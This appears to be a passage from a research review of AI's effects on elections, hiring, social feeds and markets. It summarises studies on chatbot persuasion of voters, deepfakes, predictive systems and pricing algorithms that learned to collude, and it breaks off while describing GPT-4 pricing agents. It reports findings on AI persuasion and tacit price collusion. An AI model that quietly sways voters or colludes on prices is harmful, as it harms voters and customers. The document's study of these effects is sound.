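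### Persuading people to change candidates

Opinions about a candidate may be harder to shift than opinions about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American sample was 2,306 people, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*.

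The Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that argued for the candidate they opposed moved them by roughly two to four points, while one that argued for the candidate they already supported had little effect. The effects were larger elsewhere. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases.

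David Rand, a senior researcher, said that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. If those figures are right, it is reasonable to assume a 3-point shift among people who talk to a chatbot. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about Trump.

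It is unclear whether the same thing would happen in a real campaign. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made them more guarded than ordinary voters. But they had also agreed to hear the chatbot out, which many voters wouldn't do. The people most willing to talk to a candidate's chatbot probably already support the candidate.

### AI against expert persuaders

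Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. They were paired at random with a human or an AI and didn't know which. The humans included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best of them could win £1,000.

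The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. Afterward, 43 of the human debaters studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

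The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI's replies about as long and as slow as the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters. People speak much faster than they type, so a good debater might do better against AI in a spoken argument, but the researchers didn't test that.

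In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say in surveys. But giving away 21 pence of a bonus you have just received is easier than voting against the party you have always supported. The canvassers also had to make their case in writing, which may not be their strength.

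### How long the effects last

Several of these studies contacted participants again later:

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | About four and a half months | None that they could detect |

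If a third of the effect is left on election day, the 7,500 votes in the example fall to 2,500, or to about 1,050 if 14% is left. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter much more than one the year before.

The effects of human persuasion also fade. In the 2026 study, the effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9. Voters have always forgotten campaign messages, so campaigns usually repeat them. Repeated conversations with a chatbot might sustain or strengthen the effect, but the researchers leave that question for future work.

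### The cost of getting voters to talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, studied what it would cost to persuade voters with chatbots. They first compared a chatbot with videos. In an experiment with 5,198 participants, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the subject with a chatbot. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, but the increase shrank to about 5 points after five weeks. In a second experiment, with 5,267 participants and three issues, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

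The later experiments found a bigger advantage for AI, possibly because the AI was given different instructions. Chen and his colleagues told their chatbots to build rapport and show compassion, as a good canvasser would. In their second experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 281 words over the whole conversation. The AI that beat the debaters focused on facts and wrote more than that in a single reply.

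To see what it would cost to get real people to talk, the team spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. With the cost of running the model, each conversation cost about $3.68. If 5% of conversations produce a lasting change of mind, and you count each change as a vote, the cost is

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per vote.

Paying people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated $100 for ordinary video advertisements.

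So chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison favours them. Chen and his colleagues assumed that chatbots would be as effective in real life as in the experiment. For the advertisements, they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain once nobody was forcing people to watch. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. At five cents per viewing, the median would give

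$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per vote.

The researchers acknowledge both assumptions. With less generous ones, a campaign might do better to keep buying advertisements.

Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar to talk to the chatbot, only 73 (0.9%) sent it at least two messages. At that rate, instead of the 5% in the example, the 7,500 votes would fall to about 1,300. Chen and his colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 57,000 votes. Spread across the country, those votes would change very few election results.

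### Rivals and chatbot companies

Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, but in an election the rival party can use a chatbot too. If the first campaign reaches 5% of the five million voters and gains 7,500 votes, and an equally persuasive rival reaches 4% and gains 6,000, the first campaign's net gain is only 1,500 votes. A campaign would benefit from AI only if it reached more voters or persuaded them more effectively than its rivals did.

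Rivals can also accuse the chatbot itself of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

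But competition between campaigns wouldn't protect voters from the companies that supply the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, these companies could influence the contest by deciding which positions the models will produce arguments for. This is close to Yann LeCun's worry about centralised control of AI, and it doesn't require models more intelligent than today's.

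These companies also don't have to pay anyone to start a conversation. In a survey reported by The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one American voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. If a fifth of five million voters consulted the same chatbot, and its slant changed the votes of one in a hundred of them, that would be

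5,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 10,000 votes,

with no rival chatbot to argue back. The one in a hundred is invented, and these experiments didn't investigate whether any company tilts its chatbot in this way. Campaigns have nevertheless started trying to influence the answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. Eric Wilson, who runs a similar effort on the right, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now".

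### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, people worried more about deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI) than about conversations. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database compiled by WIRED magazine and found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a copy of it to read out his typed messages.

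They estimated that each of the other 39 fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Somebody made the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" out of a video. In the American election, the News Literacy Project counted seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as fakes made with AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. People who already dislike a politician will share even a crude fake that makes her look bad, and her supporters won't believe it even if it is well made. So additional fakes mostly reach people who have already decided how to vote.

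The essay is good evidence that AI wasn't necessary for the fakes of 2024, but it doesn't measure how people voted. The database may also have missed many cases, as the authors acknowledge. And at a few hundred dollars each, a thousand fakes would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. By comparison, the fake phone message from Joe Biden that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary took 20 minutes and cost a dollar to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Misinformation can also affect people without changing their votes. A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to increase hostility between the parties.

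Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. They say persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, because voters have so much else to read and watch. They argue that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more in 2024 than AI did. Two of the main falsehoods in the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about relief after two hurricanes, spread without much help from AI.

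*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests another reason for the shortage of convincing fakes. The influencers and political consultants it studied often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because deceiving people could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If so, their restraint depends partly on the law and public disapproval, and could weaken if either does.

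### The 2026 midterms

AI played a much larger part in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Spending on such ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

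One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, and analysts and strategists think the advertisements had little effect, partly because so many of them were absurd.

They may be right, but no causal estimate of AI's effect on the result appears to exist yet. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and the advertisements could have narrowed it or, by annoying voters, widened it. Election results alone don't settle the question. Ken Paxton's supporters also used AI in the Republican primary, in an advertisement that showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat, and he won that contest before losing to Talarico. Measuring the effect would require an experiment, such as showing the advertisements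 in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with the votes elsewhere.

Foreign governments seem to have had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another, according to the analysis firm Graphika. A Russian operation used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts to target the American, Israeli and French elections at once. US intelligence agencies thought such efforts had little effect overall. Some may have gone undetected, however, and messages in private apps are especially hard to track.

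The midterms also provide little evidence about chatbots, because most of this material was videos and posts rather than conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Neither CNA nor KPBS says how many people had such conversations or how they voted afterwards.

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. For instance, fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. About 61% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. That could be a sign of the damage he describes, but people may also have been repeating warnings they had heard all year.

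## Prediction at scale and its effects on politics and public decisions

A prediction can affect people who never learn that anyone made it, whereas a chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it. Banks, employers, courts and social media companies use software to predict who will repay a loan, do a job well, commit a crime or reply to a post, and they treat people accordingly. Wrong predictions can harm people, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. Predictions can also change the thing they predict, or lead many institutions to make the same mistake at once.

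### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge him a higher interest rate, and the higher payments then make him more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route recommended as the fastest, which stops being the fastest once enough drivers take it.

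Developers normally choose a model's settings, θ, to minimise its average loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. They assume that the model has no effect on the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that occur when people act on the model with settings θ, and define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

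Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The settings appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the outcomes they have to match.

In practice, developers usually deal with a changing world by retraining the model on the latest data. Suppose a police force predicts how many offences its officers will record in a district each month. If nobody acted on the forecast, they would record 10. But the force sends more patrols where the forecast is high, and the patrols notice offences that officers would otherwise have missed, so

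recorded offences = 10 + 0.5 × predicted offences.

If the first forecast is zero, officers record 10 offences, and the retrained model predicts 10. They then record 15, so the next forecast is 15, followed by 17.5, 18.75 and so on toward 20. At 20 the forecast matches the records, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Anyone who checked it against police records would think it was perfect, although officers recorded half of those offences only because of the forecast.

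Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε is the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the settings change, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the settings or the data change. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the police example, ε is 0.5. If each extra predicted offence led to 1.5 extra recorded ones, the forecasts would go 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing until the force ran out of officers.

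When the condition holds, the starting point doesn't matter. If a force that was prejudiced against the district started with a forecast of 40, its forecasts would fall to 30, then 25, and also end up near 20. But this depends on the force adjusting its patrols gradually. Suppose there are two identical districts and only one patrol, which goes wherever the forecast is higher. Each month, residents report 10 offences in each district, and the patrol finds another 10 in the district it visits. If it starts in the east, the force records 20 offences there and 10 in the west, so the patrol goes east again every month after that. A tiny difference between the forecasts now makes a large difference to the records, so the theorem no longer applies.

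Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. If the patrols sent in response to each predicted offence prevented half an offence, the forecasts would settle at about 6.7, below the original 10. The police can't tell from an accurate forecast what would have happened without the patrols. To find out, they would have to ignore the forecast in some randomly chosen districts.

A forecaster may gain by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and one percentage point more often for every ten points added to the forecast. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 72.2%, which is also how often the coin then lands heads. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5%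 of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions affect them. It also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a bank's predictions that its customers will default could all be correct because it charged them interest rates high enough to ruin them.

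### One system, many employers

If banks replace their clerks with copies of one model, they may all accept the same forgery. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call this reliance on a shared algorithm a monoculture, after farms where a single disease can destroy the whole crop.

Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

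0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If they all use one system that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

Real employers' mistakes fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Human recruiters read the same CV and often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, and two companies that buy the same software may set it up differently.

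Kleinberg and Raghavan focus mainly on how employers can end up with worse staff by sharing a better algorithm. Suppose two firms take turns hiring from three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. An algorithm does the same but is right 80% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the best two candidates when it is right and the worst two when it is wrong. The average total value is

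0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.

If both rely on their own recruiters, they hire the best two when both recruiters are right (49% of the time) and the worst two when both are wrong (9%). The rest of the time, one firm hires the best candidate and the other hires the worst. The average is

0.49 × 12 + 0.42 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 = 10.26.

Together, the recruiters do better than the algorithm because at least one of them is right in 91% of cases. But each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if both had used recruiters.

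The loss in this example is less than 3%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in its own model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is reassuring about the average quality of hiring, but it doesn't address the harm to a candidate whom every employer rejects, which Kleinberg and Raghavan treat as a separate concern.

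### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and used machine learning to decide whom to recommend. It kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her many times.

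The software turned down about 42% of applications on average. If its decisions on each person's applications had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions and 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have received no recommendation. The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs they wanted. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected from independent decisions, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may come from having one company assess everybody. But the earlier researchers had deliberately made their applicants about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and many employers will reject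 a weak one even if each uses its own recruiter, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the shared software.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics test 939 applicants against 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for 495 jobs, and when the researchers restricted the simulation to jobs linked by shared applicants, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Also, a model's recommendation only gets an application in front of a human recruiter.

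These models scored games, but many employers are now turning to language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An employer that chooses a different leading model to avoid monoculture may therefore not avoid much of it.

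The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, the share of applicants without a single interview would have been

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, it was about 20%.

Another of their simulations showed a benefit of sharing a model. Thirty employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so the number of jobs was the same whichever software they used. When all the employers used one model, the people they hired tended to get jobs they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. The number of jobs a person had time to apply for also mattered less. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared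 a model. So monoculture may change who gets hired more than it reduces the number of people hired.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They compared ten openly available language models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. Post-training made the models better at recognising applicants whose skills and experience suited the job, and made their decisions much more alike. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

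Some of this agreement comes from models recognising the same qualifications, which employers would presumably welcome. The rest is harder to defend. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the original models to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Bone and colleagues tested fairly small models on invented applicants, so we don't know how large these effects are in real hiring.

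### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies predict which posts a user is most likely to click on, share or reply to, and put those posts at the top of his feed. His reactions then become data for the next prediction. If angry posts get more replies, the feed may show more of them, and politicians may start writing them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared posts selected by Twitter's ranking with those users would have seen in chronological order. After reading the selected posts, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. But they reported these feelings post by post, so the effect may not have lasted.

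Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, looked for longer-term effects during the 2020 American election. They gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. The experiment was part of a project by Meta, which owns both platforms, and independent academics. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the project's four papers show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

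The null result is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for a few months does little to reduce polarisation, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. The chronological feed contained less abuse on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and these changes may have offset each other. The experiment also couldn't detect effects on the whole political system. Suppose that years of ranking had encouraged politicians to write so aggressively that everybody felt five degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. People with a chronological feed would still read those politicians, so both groups would be five degrees colder and the experiment would show no difference.

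Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change one kind of content in X users' feeds and left the rest of the ranking alone. A language model identified posts that expressed things like hatred of opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 and appeared in *Science* in 2025, and 1,256 people completed it.

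| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues say that each effect of the week's reading is equivalent to about three years of change in American polarisation. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the effects may have faded soon after the final survey, which took place just after the experiment. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not afterward. The researchers found no significant change in how often people shared or liked posts. If that holds up in a larger study, a company could make its feed less hostile without losing much business.

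Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) may have partly explained the null result at Meta. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X (Nature Asia's figure) to a chronological or a ranked feed for about seven weeks. Some had already been using a chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

Turning on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. According to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the ranked feed off had little effect. It had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following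 them after it was turned off.

If something similar happened at Facebook and Instagram, the 2020 experiment came too late, because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed. Or the platforms may have differed, since Gauthier and colleagues found that X promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, while Meta's ranking may not have favoured either side.

The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such loyalties may take longer to change than a study of several weeks allows. It is also possible that they don't change. Even the effect on priorities would be modest across a whole country. If a tenth of voters started using the ranked feed, and all of them reacted like the participants, the share of voters with Republican priorities would rise by

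0.1 × 4.7 = 0.47 percentage points.

### Bad predictions and the institutions that trust them

Prediction software may be less capable than all this suggests. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that much of it predicts badly. They focus on machine-learning software that institutions use to predict something about a person's future and make decisions about that person. The bank's forecast of default would count, but the police forecast wouldn't, because it is about a district.

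Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 uses of such software, and studied eight important ones in detail. The eight include the COMPAS risk score and the hospital software that underestimated black patients' needs. The researchers identify seven flaws that they think are hard to fix by improving the software. They conclude that nobody should use such software unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

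One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic claimed that the program had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. A 2021 study found that the program's real AUC was 0.63. Doctors who believed Epic's figure would have trusted the program much more than they should have.

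The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to decide whom to detain before trial, is another example of what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. It relies on data from 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool overestimates the danger there, and courts detain too many people.

Even an accurate prediction may not tell an institution what to do. If you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a weather forecast is enough, because the umbrella won't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no decision about people that was this simple. For example, a judge may set high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail may make him more likely to do so. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly recommends evaluating predictive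 systems as interventions, not only on how well they predict.

This is a strong argument against trusting a developer's sales figures, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for their consequences, and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for some of the flaws. A poor prediction may also be better than the alternative. A hospital has to decide somehow which patients to watch, and they acknowledge that human judgement can be inconsistent, expensive and biased. They reply that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. An official can explain such a formula to the person it affects, who then has a better chance of challenging it.

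### Local harm and systemic harm

If the harm comes from institutions trusting bad predictions, the contextual view gains support. A court that checked the Public Safety Assessment against its own records could correct any error it found or stop using the tool. But hundreds of hospitals used the same sepsis program, so one company's inflated claim affected them all. Each hospital could in principle have discovered the problem itself, but it took outside researchers to find it.

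The pymetrics data support both views. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, and American regulators start to suspect discrimination when that ratio falls below 80%. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about 11% of positions fell below the threshold for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. The overall average hid the problem in these jobs, as someone who holds the contextual view would expect.

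Repeated rejection, by contrast, is invisible to anyone who examines one employer at a time. An employer can find and remove discrimination in its own hiring without learning whether other employers also reject the people it turned away. This harm is systemic, but none of these studies found anything close to a catastrophe.

The evidence that feeds harm the political system as a whole is weaker, because the experiments compared individual users. To measure the effect on what politicians write, researchers would need to change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen regions and compare those regions with the rest, which only the platforms could do. Researchers who study hiring have a similar problem, because the companies that sell the software hold most of the data on applicants' results at different employers. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants from one employer to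 another only because pymetrics gave them access to its data, and that access ended in December 2025.

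## Automated pricing and trading and their effects on markets

Pricing and trading programs react to one another. If one shop's software cuts a price, a rival's may respond within seconds, so the result depends on how the programs interact. Economists worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high, or that trading programs could all sell at once and make prices collapse. Either would affect customers, tenants and savers, whether or not automation threatens their jobs.

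### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Most countries ban rival companies from agreeing to keep prices up. But rivals can sometimes keep prices up without an agreement, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. In algorithmic collusion, pricing programs learn to charge more than the competitive price although nobody designed them to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, it kept a score for each of the 15 prices, or 3,375 scores in all. A score estimates how much profit the program will make, now and later, if it charges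 that price.

At the end of each period, the program received a reward, which was its profit:

reward = (price − cost) × quantity sold.

It then updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + δ × best score in the next situation).

α is the weight the program gives to its latest experience, and δ is how much it values profit in the next period compared with profit now. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the program has a score of 6 for undercutting its rival. It tries this and earns 0.40, more than it would have earned at the old price. But the rival responds with a low price of its own, and in the situations that follow, the program's best score is only 5.6. The new score is

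0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.40 + 0.95 × 5.6) ≈ 5.96.

So the score for undercutting falls, even though undercutting brought in more money at first. After this happens enough times, the program stops undercutting.

The programs had to experiment to discover such things, so they chose prices at random at first and less often over time. In the case Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than 2% were after a million.

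The researchers measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN).

π is the average profit per firm, πN is the profit the firms would make by competing, and πM is the profit they would make if a monopolist set both prices. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Depending on the settings, the programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90, and in the main case they averaged 0.85.

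High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' behavior had stabilized, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Both programs then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the first program's price cut unprofitable.

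Programs that were set to give little weight to future profits, or that had no memory of past prices, ended up close to competitive prices. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment was keeping prices high, since it could not deter either kind of program. Adding competitors weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

### Is the simulation realistic?

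The most obvious objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If a shop changed its price every five minutes, that would take

850,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 8 years,

and most shops would have replaced their software, or gone out of business, by then. Prices did start to rise much earlier. A company could also train its program in a simulation before using it, but this helps less than you might expect. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

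Another objection is that the market was too simple, with steady demand and both firms using the same software. The index stayed fairly high when demand varied at random, but it fell below 0.60 when a competitor kept entering and leaving. The researchers tested these complications separately, while a real market has many of them at once.

The result may also depend on the choice of Q-learning. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning methods in a simulated market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Every pairing ran for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB, 20 ended with competitive prices. But two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices almost as high as the simulation allowed. A competition authority would therefore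 need to know which software the sellers use to judge whether a particular market is safe.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence avoids some of these problems. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived.

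A station might buy the software because its market was already changing, for instance because a competitor had closed. In that case, its profits would have risen even without the software. The study therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting to events in one town.

Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 version of their paper that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped stations understand their customers better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In an early version, they reported that in places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

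The 28% increase is in the station's margin, not the price drivers pay. If petrol costs €1.50 a litre and the station keeps 8 cents, a 28% higher margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.5% of the price. A driver would barely notice, but the total across a country could be large.

The study is the best evidence that something like the simulated result happens in real markets, but it doesn't show how the programs worked. The stations' software may have learned to avoid price wars, as in the simulation, or two stations in the same town may have bought their software from the same supplier, whose program treated them alike.

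### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need years of trial and error because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, read the notes it had written for itself, and set a price. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

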